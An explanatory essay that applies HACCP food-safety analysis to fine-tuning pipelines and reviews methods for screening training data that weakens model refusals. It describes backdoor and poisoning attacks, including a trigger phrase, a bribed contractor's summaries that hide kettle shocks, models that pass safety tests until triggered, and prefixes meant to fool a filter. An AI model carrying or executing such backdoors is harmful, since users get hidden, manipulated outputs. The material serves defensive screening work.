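Suppose a juice company has an open blending tank and a line of sealed bottles. A worker could add poison to the tank in seconds, and it would mix evenly into thousands of bottles. To poison the sealed bottles, the worker would have to open them one by one. The company would probably identify the tank as an actionable process step, the rule's term for a step where a protective measure is essential. It could lock the hatch, restrict access to the room, or have people work there in pairs.

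In HACCP, a company starts with a hazard and looks for a step that controls it, whereas in the vulnerability assessment it starts with a step and considers what a person could do there. It therefore doesn't need to predict which poison someone will use. The rule also doesn't require a critical limit such as 74°C, since a locked hatch has nothing comparable to measure. The company still has to monitor the lock, correct failures and verify that the measure is in place.

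The FDA treats fraud for profit differently, expecting companies to include it in their ordinary hazard analysis because it has a known motive and often follows a known pattern. In 2008, Chinese milk suppliers were found to have added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, to watered-down milk. The standard protein test measured nitrogen, so the milk passed, and hundreds of thousands of infants fell ill. The suppliers had picked a chemical that would pass the test, whereas ordinary contamination escapes detection by chance.

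### Did the 1996 rule reduce salmonella?

The first results looked good. Inspectors collected samples from large plants between January 1998 and January 1999, and FSIS compared them with surveys from before the rule.

| Product | Samples in first year | Positive before the rule | Positive in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler carcasses | 5,697 | 20.0% | 10.9% |
| Pig carcasses | 1,532 | 8.7% | 6.5% |
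| Ground beef | 1,184 | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| Ground turkey | 748 | 49.9% | 36.4% |

Salmonella became less common in all four products, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of HACCP. The samples came only from large plants and did not represent all production. The rule also introduced HACCP plans at the same time as written cleaning procedures, tests for *E. coli*, and salmonella limits with consequences for plants that failed. A plant might have improved because it had found the right control points, or because an inspector would be counting positive carcasses. FSIS thought it unlikely that HACCP explained the whole reduction.

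The effect on illness is harder still to measure. NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken-industry newsletter, describes a model that estimated at least 190,000 fewer salmonella cases from chicken in 2000 than in 1995. *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (Food Safety News, 2012) mentions that Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, who built the model, worked for FSIS, so the agency's own staff were assessing its rule. Comparing two years also cannot separate the rule's effect from any improvement that would have happened anyway.

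Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009) expected salmonella hospitalizations to decline faster under the new rule. In *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, they took 27,790 hospital records of older Americans with salmonella infections from 1991 to 2004, adjusted for the seasons, and compared the trends before and after the start of 1997. Nationally, the hospitalization rate fell by a little under 5% a year in both periods, with no detectable difference (p = 0.92). The decline became faster on the Pacific coast, while in one southern region an earlier decline stopped.

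This weakens the case for a large effect but doesn't rule one out. The study had no comparison group, and the rate might have stopped falling without the rule. The patients could have caught salmonella from eggs or any other source. The chosen date was also rather early, since salmonella testing at large plants began only in January 1998.

Later figures are no easier to interpret. In *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry*, Williams, Ebel and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 650,000 FSIS samples from 2000 to 2018. They found an overall reduction that varied between products and over time, but couldn't identify the causes from the data. FSIS reported in 2022 that the number of positive chicken samples had more than halved in five years, but the estimated rate of human infection from all sources had stayed about the same for two decades.

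Chicken's small share of illness may explain part of that puzzle. FSIS attributes about 17% of foodborne salmonella illness to chicken, so halving those cases would reduce the total by less than a tenth, which is easy to miss in a national estimate. The tests may also have measured the wrong thing. For most of this period they recorded only whether salmonella was present, so a carcass with a few cells counted the same as one with millions. They also counted all types of salmonella alike, so a plant could meet its limit while the more dangerous types became more common. Fewer than a hundred of the more than 2,500 known types are associated with human illness, and *Salmonella Enteritidis in Broiler Chickens, United States, 2000–2005* found that one of the types that often makes people ill was turning up in more slaughterhouses.

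The clearest evidence for HACCP comes from Swedish feed mills. *The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point* (Wierup, 2023) describes a mill that repeatedly tested its finished feed in 1981 and 1982 and found no salmonella, yet the feed infected 80 of the 197 chicken flocks that received it. In 1991 the industry adopted a system based on HACCP, with regular samples from five places along the production line. Over the next 15 years, the share of positive samples fell from about 2% to 0.3%, and infected flocks fell from about 40 a year to fewer than five.

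Other things changed here too. The state had stopped paying farmers for destroyed flocks in 1984, which gave them a stronger reason to prevent infection. There are no comparable mill samples from before 1991. The five "critical control points" were places to collect dust and other material, and sampling there doesn't kill anything. The mills had already been heating poultry feed since 1972. The new system added a way to find contamination inside the mill and a duty to act on it.

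Even with HACCP, the safety of Swedish feed mills still depended on the ingredients they bought. Before outbreaks in 2004 and 2005, one company largely replaced a reliable source of soymeal with imports from plants whose salmonella record was unknown or poor. Feed from two of its mills then infected 78 pig herds, even though Swedish mills had to test such ingredients before use and treat any batch that tested positive. Wierup attributes this to incoming contamination that was probably too heavy for the controls, and to the company's poor management of its HACCP monitoring.

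## The HACCP decision tree applied to a fine-tuning pipeline

No published work appears to apply HACCP to fine-tuning data, and nobody has tried the analysis below on a working pipeline. But engineers have adapted related methods to machine learning, including the military technique that HACCP drew on.

### Related methods

That technique is failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists how each step of a process could fail. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics. The paper divides machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model, and pairs each possible failure with a remedy. For example, corrupt data can lead to wrong predictions, and the remedy is to check the data automatically against a fixed format.

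The team scores each failure for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. Suppose that, on the usual scale of 1 to 10, a team gives a backdoor 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 10 for detection, and a common formatting error 4, 8 and 4. The backdoor gets 100 and the formatting error 128, so the team would deal with the formatting error first. The team can use these numbers to decide which failures to work on, but not to tell whether a later step makes an earlier check unnecessary, which HACCP's third question covers.

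Timing matters more in other methods. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), the analyst considers whether using each control, leaving it out, using it too early or too late, or stopping it too soon could cause harm. One example is a filter that removes outliers from criminal-justice data before anyone has dealt with the missing values. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) extends a method from the chemical industry to how developers collect and process training data.

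### A file from a new contractor

Suppose the firm that wants a summarising model has 1,000 conversations summarised by its own staff, and buys 300 more from a contractor it has never used. It trains an open model on its own machines, so it controls all six steps from receipt to release.

The firm's team first decides which hazards are significant. The contractor may have padded the file with conversations from an unfiltered chatbot, which answers dangerous requests in some of them. The likelihood of a backdoor is harder to estimate because the firm has no record of past attacks. The team includes backdoors because the harm could be serious, much as the FDA requires food companies to consider deliberate poisoning.

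For question 1, the team considers whether prerequisite programmes are enough. For training data, these include a written specification for suppliers, a record of where each row came from, and limits on who can edit the files. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security organisation, compares outside data to outside software components, which a firm has to manage as part of its supply chain. These precautions may well be enough for the staff's own summaries. They aren't enough for the contractor's file, because a dishonest supplier can also sign a specification. The answer for the 300 rows is therefore no at every step.

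### Openly harmful examples

A content filter can check all 300 rows at receipt, so a control exists at that step. But the firm can run the same filter after mixing, when the training file is final, so receipt would not be a CCP under Codex Alimentarius. The cleaning and formatting step isn't a CCP either, because deleting duplicates and personal details leaves the harmful answers in place.

Filtering the final file is a better candidate. It could be effective enough to pass question 4, but only if the filter misses very few harmful examples. If the file contained 100 and the filter caught 90, ten would remain. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, although the training set contained no clean data.

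The result then depends on question 3, whether a later step will control the hazard. During training, the firm can limit how far the weights move from their original values. At evaluation, it can test the model's refusals and withhold a model that fails. After release, it can filter the model's answers before customers see them.

Evaluation resembles the metal detector at the end of the chicken line. The firm has only one model to test, but can test it on only a sample of the requests people might make. If the model complies with 98% of harmful requests, as in the dialogue experiment of Hu and colleagues, almost any sample will reveal the problem. But a few leftover harmful rows might raise compliance by only a few percentage points. Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores change with the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of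 words, so a model near the pass mark could fail one test and pass the next.

Ingestion is a critical control point for openly harmful examples only if no later step reliably removes them. This depends on how well the later controls perform, which the decision tree can't determine.

The filter and the evaluation might also be sufficient only together, which would make both CCPs. If each missed one contaminated file in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. But their misses are probably related, because a file with a few subtle bad rows is hard for the filter to catch and has a small effect on the test score.

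### Backdoor data

Some backdoors consist of openly harmful examples with a trigger attached, like the detective-story requests that end in "blue teapot". A good content filter would catch these, because it can recognise the harmful answer without knowing the trigger. Backdoors whose answers look normal are harder to catch.

Suppose the maker of the Aurora kettle is secretly paying the contractor. In 50 of the 300 rows, a customer complains that the kettle gave them an electric shock, and the summary leaves out the shock. Each of these summaries looks hasty. The trained model learns to leave out electric shocks whenever a customer mentions the kettle, but it reports other complaints properly.

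A content filter would find nothing wrong at receipt, and cleaning wouldn't help. The firm could screen the final file by estimating how training on each row would change the model, but this is unproven for backdoors. Hu and colleagues propose such a method but explicitly exclude backdoors that can get past the safety evaluation.

Evaluation catches the problem only if the tests include the trigger. If one conversation in 2,000 mentions the kettle, a set of 60 test conversations has about a 3% chance of including a mention. If the trigger is made of invented words, the chance is practically zero. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns of an attack in which the data look harmless and the model behaves well in tests until someone uses the trigger.

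Monitoring after release can help when the triggered answer is visibly dangerous, such as a bomb recipe, but it would not flag an ordinary-looking summary with a sentence missing. If the firm gives customers the model's weights, it can't be sure that anyone will monitor the answers, just as the maker of a soup mix can't be sure that anyone will boil the soup.

The table gives the team's answers for the contractor's file. "Open" means the answer depends on how well the screens or the later controls work.

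| Hazard | Step | Q1: Prerequisites enough? | Q2: Control exists here? | Q3: Later step will do it? | Q4: Effective here? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful examples | Receipt | No | Yes, content filter | Yes, same filter after mixing | – | Not a CCP |
| Openly harmful examples | Cleaning and formatting | No | No | – | – | Not a CCP |
| Openly harmful examples | Mixing, once the file is final | No | Yes, content filter | Open | Yes, if it misses very few | CCP unless a later step is enough |
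| Openly harmful examples | Training | No | Yes, limits on weight changes | Open | Open | Open |
| Openly harmful examples | Evaluation | No | Yes, safety tests | Open | Open | Open |
| Openly harmful examples | Release | No | Yes, filter on answers | No | Open | Open |
| Backdoor with normal-looking answers | Receipt | No | No | – | – | Not a CCP |
| Backdoor with normal-looking answers | Cleaning and formatting | No | No | – | – | Not a CCP |
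| Backdoor with normal-looking answers | Mixing, once the file is final | No | Unproven screens | Open | Open | Open |
| Backdoor with normal-looking answers | Training | No | Unproven | Open | Open | Open |
| Backdoor with normal-looking answers | Evaluation | No | Yes, tests | No | Not without the trigger | Change the process |
| Backdoor with normal-looking answers | Release | No | No | – | – | Not a CCP |

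If the answer to the open questions about the backdoor turns out to be no, the firm has to change the process or the product. It could buy only the conversations and have its own staff write the summaries, or it could do without the contractor entirely. Writing 300 summaries at five minutes each would take 25 hours, which may cost less than any reliable search for a backdoor.

### Why check before training?

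The simplest argument for screening data before training is that deleting a bad row works only then. Food producers rarely have this option, since a plant can't separate the salmonella from a raw chicken. Screening data also avoids the sampling problem, because software can read every row. Any bad rows that get through are ones the screen misclassified.

Deleting the row is cheap, but finding it may not be. The score that Hu and colleagues compute for each row costs about as much computing as one training pass over the whole file. They therefore train and test first, so that clean files need no scoring. Whether this saves money depends on how many files are contaminated. Let E be the number of training passes, s the cost of screening measured in passes, and q the share of files that are contaminated. Screening first costs s + E for every file. Training first costs E for every file and another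 s + E for each contaminated one, so it is cheaper on average when

q < s / (s + E)

If training takes three passes and screening the data uses as much compute as one training pass, training first uses less compute when fewer than 25% of files are contaminated. A screen that only runs the text through the model, without computing gradients, uses roughly a third as much compute as a training pass and lowers the threshold to 10%. These figures leave out the compute used for testing and assume that retraining once is enough. A provider whose customers mostly upload clean files would save money by training and testing the model before screening the data. But this assumes that the test detects the contamination, so the case for screening first is strongest for hazards that the test is likely to miss.

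Checking the data also lets the firm trace a problem to its supplier. If the filter flags 12 of the contractor's 300 rows and none of the staff's 1,000, the firm has a reason to distrust the contractor's other 288. A poor safety score after training wouldn't show which supplier was responsible. To trace problems this way, the firm has to record the source of each row and keep that record through cleaning and shuffling. Codex Alimentarius recommends similar records for ingredients, including the supplier, the date of receipt and the quantity.

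Section 13.2.8 of the Codex, the rule on incoming materials that applied to drug residues in chicken, provides a third argument. By analogy, a firm shouldn't accept a file it knows contains harmful examples if it has no later control that can deal with them. The rule covers only known contaminants, although the section also calls for inspection and laboratory tests where appropriate. It counts sorting as a control, so the firm may accept a contaminated file if it will delete the bad rows before training. The rule therefore supports a check at some point during ingestion, but not necessarily at receipt.

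### What nobody knows at receipt

The main argument against checking early is that the risk of a row depends on the model. Hu and colleagues start from an ideal measure of a row's harm:

harm of a row = safety of the model trained without it − safety of the model trained with it

Both terms are averages over the randomness in training. They depend on the original model, the training settings and all the other rows, so the harm isn't a property of the row alone. Cao and colleagues found that training on school arithmetic mostly left refusals intact but weakened them considerably in one of their models. An inspector who approved the arithmetic without knowing which model the firm would train could have missed that harm.

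The measure can also mislead in a badly contaminated file. If 100 rows each teach the model to comply with harmful requests, removing one changes almost nothing because the other 99 do the same damage, so each row would score close to zero. Hu and colleagues therefore calculate their practical score on the original model, before it is trained on the file.

This argument applies mainly to safety-degrading examples, which may be harmless for some models. It is weaker for openly harmful examples, because an answer that explains how to build a bomb is bad training data for practically any model that is supposed to refuse such requests.

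A second argument is that the firm may not know the final mixture when a file arrives, so a check at receipt would miss any later changes. The contractor's rows might come in March and the staff's in May. The team might then count the contractor's rows twice to balance the two sources, or add to every row a system prompt telling the model to obey the user. Someone with access to the shared folder could also insert new rows.

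### At receipt or just before training

Both objections apply mainly to checking at receipt. By the time training is about to start, the firm has chosen the model and can read every example in its final form, with its system prompt and its weight in the mixture. Ingestion therefore needs two different checks, one at receipt and one just before training.

At receipt, the firm can compare the file with the specification, record its source and run a lightweight content filter. If the file is bad enough, the firm can return it before doing any cleaning. These checks are like a chicken plant's supplier checks, which keep contamination low enough for the main control to handle.

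If the firm needs a main control before training, it belongs after mixing. Screens that use the model's internal representations also belong there, because they need the vectors that a particular model produces for the finished text. A firm that always trains the same model with the same template could run them earlier, but would still have to guard against later changes to the file.

The model must train on exactly the data that passed the final check. Otherwise the firm repeats the mistake of a plant that cooks its meat properly and then lets listeria reach it on the slicer. The firm can guard against this by calculating a checksum (a short code that changes if the text changes) for the approved file and allowing training only on a file with the same checksum.

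The approval also applies to only one model. Codex Alimentarius calls for a review of the HACCP system after any significant change, such as new equipment, and a new base model is at least as significant. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the scheduled removal date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A customer who reuses an old training file with another model should screen it again.

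### Where providers put their checks

A provider that trains models for customers usually receives the training file in nearly final form. At OpenAI, for example, a customer creating a fine-tuning job must specify the base model, the training file and the training method, so the provider knows which model will be trained before training starts. The provider can then receive the file almost immediately before training, which removes much of the objection to an early check.

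Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an older page, describes checks on both the data and the finished model. Before training, an automatic check looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm in the data. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the problem. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks its deployment if it produces harmful content too often. Customers can't change the thresholds. They don't pay for a job that fails either check, so Microsoft bears the cost of training a model it then rejects.

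The newer guide, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, describes checks on the format, text encoding and size of uploaded files. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft completes its safety evaluations before letting the customer deploy the partly trained model.

OpenAI's documented check comes after training. The *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes tests of the finished model in 13 safety categories, including hate, propaganda and instructions for illegal acts. Each category has a pass mark, and OpenAI blocks a model that misses any of them. According to its *Safety checks* page, the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models and monitors requests to GPT-5 and later models, which can lead to a customer losing access.

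Customers' reports suggest that OpenAI checks the data too. According to an error message quoted in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on the company's forum, the moderation system had blocked a customer's training file. One possible reason given was "too many examples" that violated the usage policies, which suggests a limit for the file as a whole. The customer had already run every row through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them, so the internal check seems to work differently.

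Another customer's log, in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, shows the order of the steps. OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds, trained the model for about 47 minutes and then began the safety evaluation. The job failed because the evaluation hit an internal error three times. Each post describes a single case, and neither shows how well the checks work.

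OpenAI is closing this service. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Customers' fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

It isn't established whether Google or Amazon screens training data for safety or tests the finished model before release. Google Cloud limits the length of training examples for its Gemini models, and its *Responsible AI* page advises customers to test the safety of their applications and monitor them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes checks on models in use. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS may use automated systems to detect violations of its terms on Bedrock, its main service for running AI models. *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers that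 look for harmful content once customers deploy their customised Nova models.

| Provider | Safety check on the data | Safety check on the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, according to an older page | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, according to a customer's report | Yes |
| Google Cloud | Not established | Not established |
| AWS | Not established | Not established |

Microsoft's data check covers four kinds of harmful content, so it should catch many openly harmful examples. A picnic packing list fits none of the four, even if training on enough such lists would weaken the model's refusals. Microsoft has to rely on its test of the finished model to catch that kind of damage.

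## Screening examples by the model's internal representations

Whether a harmless training example, such as a picnic packing list, weakens a model's refusals depends partly on features that content filters aren't designed to check, such as the format of the answer. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 random examples from Alpaca, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0% to 13%. When they rewrote the same 100 answers as numbered or bulleted lists and trained the original model on those instead, the ASR reached 55.5%.

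### Why content filters miss these examples

Turning an answer into a list hardly changes its meaning, so a content filter would treat both versions alike. He and colleagues suspect that training on harmless lists does damage through the first few words of each answer. Safety training seems to act mostly on the opening of an answer, which in a refusal is something like "I'm sorry, but". A model that has learned to open with "1." would therefore skip the refusal.

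Filters do much better at detecting harmful content, which they were built to do. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard and a GPT-4o judge on sets of bad medical and financial advice, and both flagged between 76% and 99% of the examples. The researchers also built training sets that contained no harmful content but taught a model a false fact about recent events. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any such set and GPT-4o at most 1.2%, although training on some of the sets made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

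A stricter filter wouldn't necessarily help. Hu and colleagues plotted several data sets' scores from OpenAI's moderation tool, and the "obedient agent" conversations scored no higher than ordinary dialogues. If the scores overlap completely, a threshold low enough to catch the bad rows will also remove the good ones.

A screen for safety-degrading examples therefore has to estimate what training on a row would do to the model. It can base the estimate on the representations the model forms when it processes the row, or on the gradient the row would contribute to training.

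### Comparing a row with known harmful answers

The method that He and colleagues call representation matching needs the model, the candidate rows and a few openly harmful requests with harmful answers. Ten were enough. The model reads each row from start to finish, and the screen keeps the vector for the last token of the answer. It then measures how closely that vector points in the same direction as the vector of each harmful example, using the cosine similarity:

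cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product (found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results) and |a| is the length of a. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The method returns the rows closest to the harmful examples.

The ranking worked very well on Alpaca, where training on the 100 rows closest to the harmful examples gave an ASR of 71%, compared with 13% for random rows and 66% for 100 openly harmful ones. On Dolly, the closest rows gave 32% and random rows 8%. But on a set of school arithmetic problems the ranking was reversed: the 100 closest rows gave an ASR of 18%, and the 100 furthest gave 47%. A row can resemble harmful text in the model's internal representations without changing the weights the way harmful text would.

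Li and colleagues changed two things in their method, LARF (Layer-Aware Representation Filtering). They look for the layer that matters most to refusals, and they compare each row with refusals as well as with harmful answers.

To find the layer, they use 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill time. A safety-trained model wrongly refuses some of these, and small changes to the model can tip many of them one way or the other. The researchers strengthen one layer by multiplying its weights by 1 + α, count the refusals, then weaken the same layer by multiplying its original weights by 1 − α and count again. The layer's sensitivity is

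k = (refusals when strengthened − refusals when weakened) / α

They try α = 0.1 and α = 0.2 for every layer from the 11th upward and keep the larger k for each. In Llama 3.1, the most sensitive layer was the 13th, with k = 310. That corresponds to a difference of 31 refusals out of 110 if α was 0.1, or 62 if it was 0.2. In Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba, it was the 18th layer.

The reference examples are 100 harmful requests, five from each of 20 categories. Each request appears once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal. The model reads them all, and LARF averages the vectors at the chosen layer to get one "unsafe" reference and one "safe" reference. A candidate row with vector r then gets the score

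score = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe)

A high score means that the row looks more like compliance with a harmful request than like a refusal.

### The score in two dimensions

Real representations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the unsafe reference is (4, 3) and the safe reference is (3, 4), both of length 5. The picnic list has the vector (12, 5), of length 13. Its similarity to the unsafe reference is (4 × 12 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 63/65, or 0.97. Its similarity to the safe reference is (3 × 12 + 4 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 56/65, or 0.86. The score is the first similarity minus the second, 0.11.

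| Row | Vector | Similarity to unsafe | Similarity to safe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic packing list | (12, 5) | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Twenty party games, with rules | (24, 7) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Two-line summary of a complaint | (8, 15) | 0.91 | 0.99 | −0.08 |

All three rows look similar to the unsafe reference, even the summary. The two references are also close to each other (their cosine similarity is 0.96) because both come from text about the same requests. Subtracting removes much of what they share and changes the order of the rows. The party games are slightly less similar to harmful answers than the packing list is, but much less similar to refusals, so they score higher.

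When Li and colleagues scored rows by the unsafe reference alone, the 1,000 rows ranked most unsafe did less damage to Llama 3 than when they used both references, and the 1,000 ranked safest did more. He and colleagues had found the same in a version of their method that compares gradients. With only harmful examples as a reference, the 100 Alpaca rows ranked safest gave an attack success rate of 53%, and the 100 ranked most harmful gave 47%. Once they added refusals as a second reference, the rows ranked safest gave 4% and those ranked most harmful gave 67%.

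### Training on the worst-ranked rows

The obvious way to test a ranking is to train one model on the highest-ranked examples and another on the lowest-ranked, then compare the results. Li and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

| 1,000 training rows | ASR with Alpaca | ASR with Dolly |
|---|---|---|
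| None (original model) | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Best-ranked by LARF | 0% | 1% |
| Random | 18.5% | 51% |
| Worst-ranked by LARF | 39% | 85% |
| Worst-ranked by the gradient method of He and colleagues | 12.5% | 50.5% |

LARF clearly separates the most damaging rows from the least damaging in both data sets, but its lead over the older gradient method depends on the model. On Llama 3 with Alpaca, the two were nearly level, at 35.5% and 35%. On Llama 3 with Dolly, LARF's 78.5% was slightly below the 82% of GradSafe, another gradient method. However, GradSafe's best-ranked rows were almost as damaging as its worst-ranked ones, so it would be of little use for choosing which rows to keep.

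The rows that LARF ranked worst tended to be long lists. For Llama 3.1, 872 of the 1,000 worst Alpaca rows had answers written point by point, compared with an average of 276 in every 1,000. Their average length was 349 tokens, against 138 overall. A few lines of code could find long lists, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether LARF does better than such a rule. He and colleagues did compare lists picked at random with lists picked by representation matching. Training on 100 random Alpaca lists gave an ASR of 39%, while training on the 100 rows that representation matching picked, which were also all lists, gave 71%. So format accounts for a good part of the damage, and the representations add information about which lists are worst.

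The results for the best-ranked rows also need care, because the answers in the best Dolly rows averaged about 18 tokens. A model trained on them may reply to a harmful request so briefly that the judge finds nothing harmful, even if the model hasn't learned to refuse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had a similar problem with models that answered in single letters.

The firm that wants a summarising model would probably find that most of its own rows score low, because two-line summaries are very different from long lists. General chatbot conversations that the contractor used as padding would score higher. The firm could use the scores to decide which rows to read first, though a high score wouldn't prove that the contractor had cheated.

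Alpaca has about 52,000 rows, so the test covers the worst 2% and the best 2%. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier methods for concentrating on such extremes and doing poorly on rows of intermediate risk. LARF scores every row, so the objection applies more to how researchers test it than to the formula. But the objection is fair, because a firm would remove the worst rows and train on everything else, including the middle, and the gain from doing that is much smaller than the gap in the table suggests.

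### Scoring with several other models

LARF normally uses the model that the firm means to train, known as the target model. It also reduces all harmful answers to one average vector. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, published in July, try to do without both. (A different method, also called *DataShield* (2026), appeared a month earlier and measures how far a row shifts relative to a "compliance direction" at one layer.)

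An average can be misleading when the examples point in several directions. Suppose half the harmful answers have the vector (1, 0) and the other half have (0, 1). Their average points halfway between the two, so its cosine similarity to either is only 0.71. DataShield instead keeps a subspace, a set of directions that together cover most of the examples. Here the subspace would contain both vectors, so each kind of harmful answer would fit it perfectly.

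The directions come from the same sort of reference examples that LARF uses. For each reference vector h, DataShield forms the matrix hhᵀ, whose entries are the products of every pair of entries in h. It averages these matrices over the harmful answers and takes the 16 main eigenvectors, the directions along which the harmful answers are strongest. The refusals get 16 directions of their own. A new row's alignment with a subspace is the share of its squared length that lies inside it:

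φ(h, U) = |UUᵀh|² / |h|²

The columns of U are the 16 directions, and UUᵀh is the part of h that lies in the subspace. For example, a row with the vector (6, 2, 3) has a squared length of 36 + 4 + 9 = 49. If the unsafe subspace covers the first two coordinates, the row's alignment with it is (36 + 4)/49, or 0.82. If the safe subspace covers the last two, the alignment is (4 + 9)/49, or 0.27. The row's score is the difference, 0.55. The second coordinate belongs to both subspaces, so its contribution cancels out in the subtraction.

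DataShield does this separately in three chat models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In each model, it joins the vectors from the three layers most sensitive to refusals. It then averages the three models' scores, so one unusual score doesn't determine the result by itself. For example, a row with scores of 0.55, 0.10 and −0.05 would get a final score of 0.20.

Wu and colleagues then removed the worst 20% of Alpaca and trained four models that they had not used for scoring. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests that Qi and colleagues compiled.

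| Model trained on Alpaca | No rows removed | Random 20% removed | Worst 20% by LARF removed | Worst 20% by DataShield removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 62.0% | 59.1% | 26.3% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.1% | 41.8% | 22.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.1% | 29.5% | 18.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% | 8.8% |

Random removal made little difference, so the improvement doesn't come from training on less data. The models also stayed about as useful as they were without filtering. Phi-3-medium's score on a general helpfulness test fell only from 68.2% to 67.8%. But the comparison doesn't include the models before fine-tuning, so it's hard to say how much of the remaining 17.2% comes from training on Alpaca.

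The comparison also puts LARF at a slight disadvantage, because LARF works best with the target model. In a second test, on Dolly, Wu and colleagues gave LARF access to the target, and DataShield still had the lower ASR. For Phi-3-medium, this access lowered LARF's ASR from 28.1% to 20.1%, close to DataShield's 19.1%. For Gemma 3 12B it barely helped, and LARF's ASR was 17.2%, compared with 5.5% for DataShield.

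It is less clear whether the lower ASR comes from the subspaces or from using three models. When Wu and colleagues replaced the subspaces with average vectors, the ASR for Phi-3-medium on Dolly rose from 19.1% to 28.1%. However, the figures for this version are identical to LARF's in the main comparison on all three models tested. If they come from the same runs, the two versions may differ in more than the use of subspaces. Using more models generally lowered the ASR, but going from three to four lowered it only from 13.4% to 13.1%.

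DataShield can also screen parts of an answer. It splits the answer into short pieces at punctuation and line breaks, and scores each piece by how much it raises the answer's alignment with the unsafe subspace. It scores the increase because a token's vector also reflects the tokens before it. If the difference between unsafe and safe alignment runs 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 over four tokens, only the second token adds anything, although the last two also have high values. The riskiest pieces stay in the text as context, but the loss ignores them, so the model isn't trained to produce them. Phi-3-medium had an ASR of 11.2% after training on Alpaca this way. But over all the tests, masking pieces did about as well as removing whole rows, with an average ASR of 14.9% against 15.1%.

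### Following the gradient

A filter can screen a row by its gradient, which shows how training on the row would change the weights, rather than by how the model represents it. Hu and colleagues would ideally measure a row's harm as the difference in safety between a model trained without the row and one trained with it. Their method, GradShield, uses the gradient to approximate this difference.

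Let S be some measure of the model's safety and ∇S its gradient, which points in the direction in weight space that raises S fastest. If a row has the gradient g and the learning rate is η, one training step on that row changes the weights by −ηg. The change in safety is then approximately −η(g · ∇S), so the row's score is

score = g · ∇S

A positive score means that training on the row lowers safety. With only two weights, suppose ∇S = (2, 1) and a row has the gradient (0.3, −0.1). Its score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers S by about 0.05. A row with the gradient (−0.2, 0.4) would change the weights more, but its score is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, because it moves them at right angles to the safety gradient. (In practice, Hu and colleagues also allow for the adjustments that training software makes to the gradient.)

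The approximation is most accurate when the learning rate is small and the run is short. It also needs a safety measure with a gradient, which the ASR lacks because it only counts answers. The substitute, S, is the original model's logit for "I" minus its logit for "Sure" as the first word of its reply to one harmful request. Refusals tend to start with "I cannot" and harmful answers with "Sure, here is". A logit is the raw score that the model turns into a probability, and a difference of 3 makes "I" about 20 times as likely as "Sure".

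Hu and colleagues tried to fool GradShield by putting "I can help with this" at the start of every harmful training answer. The attack success rate rose to 100% without a filter and was 7% with GradShield. They also found that one harmful request was enough to score the examples, since scores based on a single request had a correlation of 0.92 with averages over nine others.

In the main tests, the researchers filtered a mixture of 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful rows before training on it. They counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance.

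| Harmful rows added | No filter | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful answers | 98% | 75% | 7% | 1% |
| Toxic conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data | 16% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| "Obedient agent" conversations | 75% | 29% | 53% | 1% |

For openly harmful answers, the choice of content filter matters far more than switching from Llama Guard to GradShield. The toxic conversations did little damage to begin with. The ASR is five points higher with moderation than without it, but that gap is well within chance on a test of only 100 requests.

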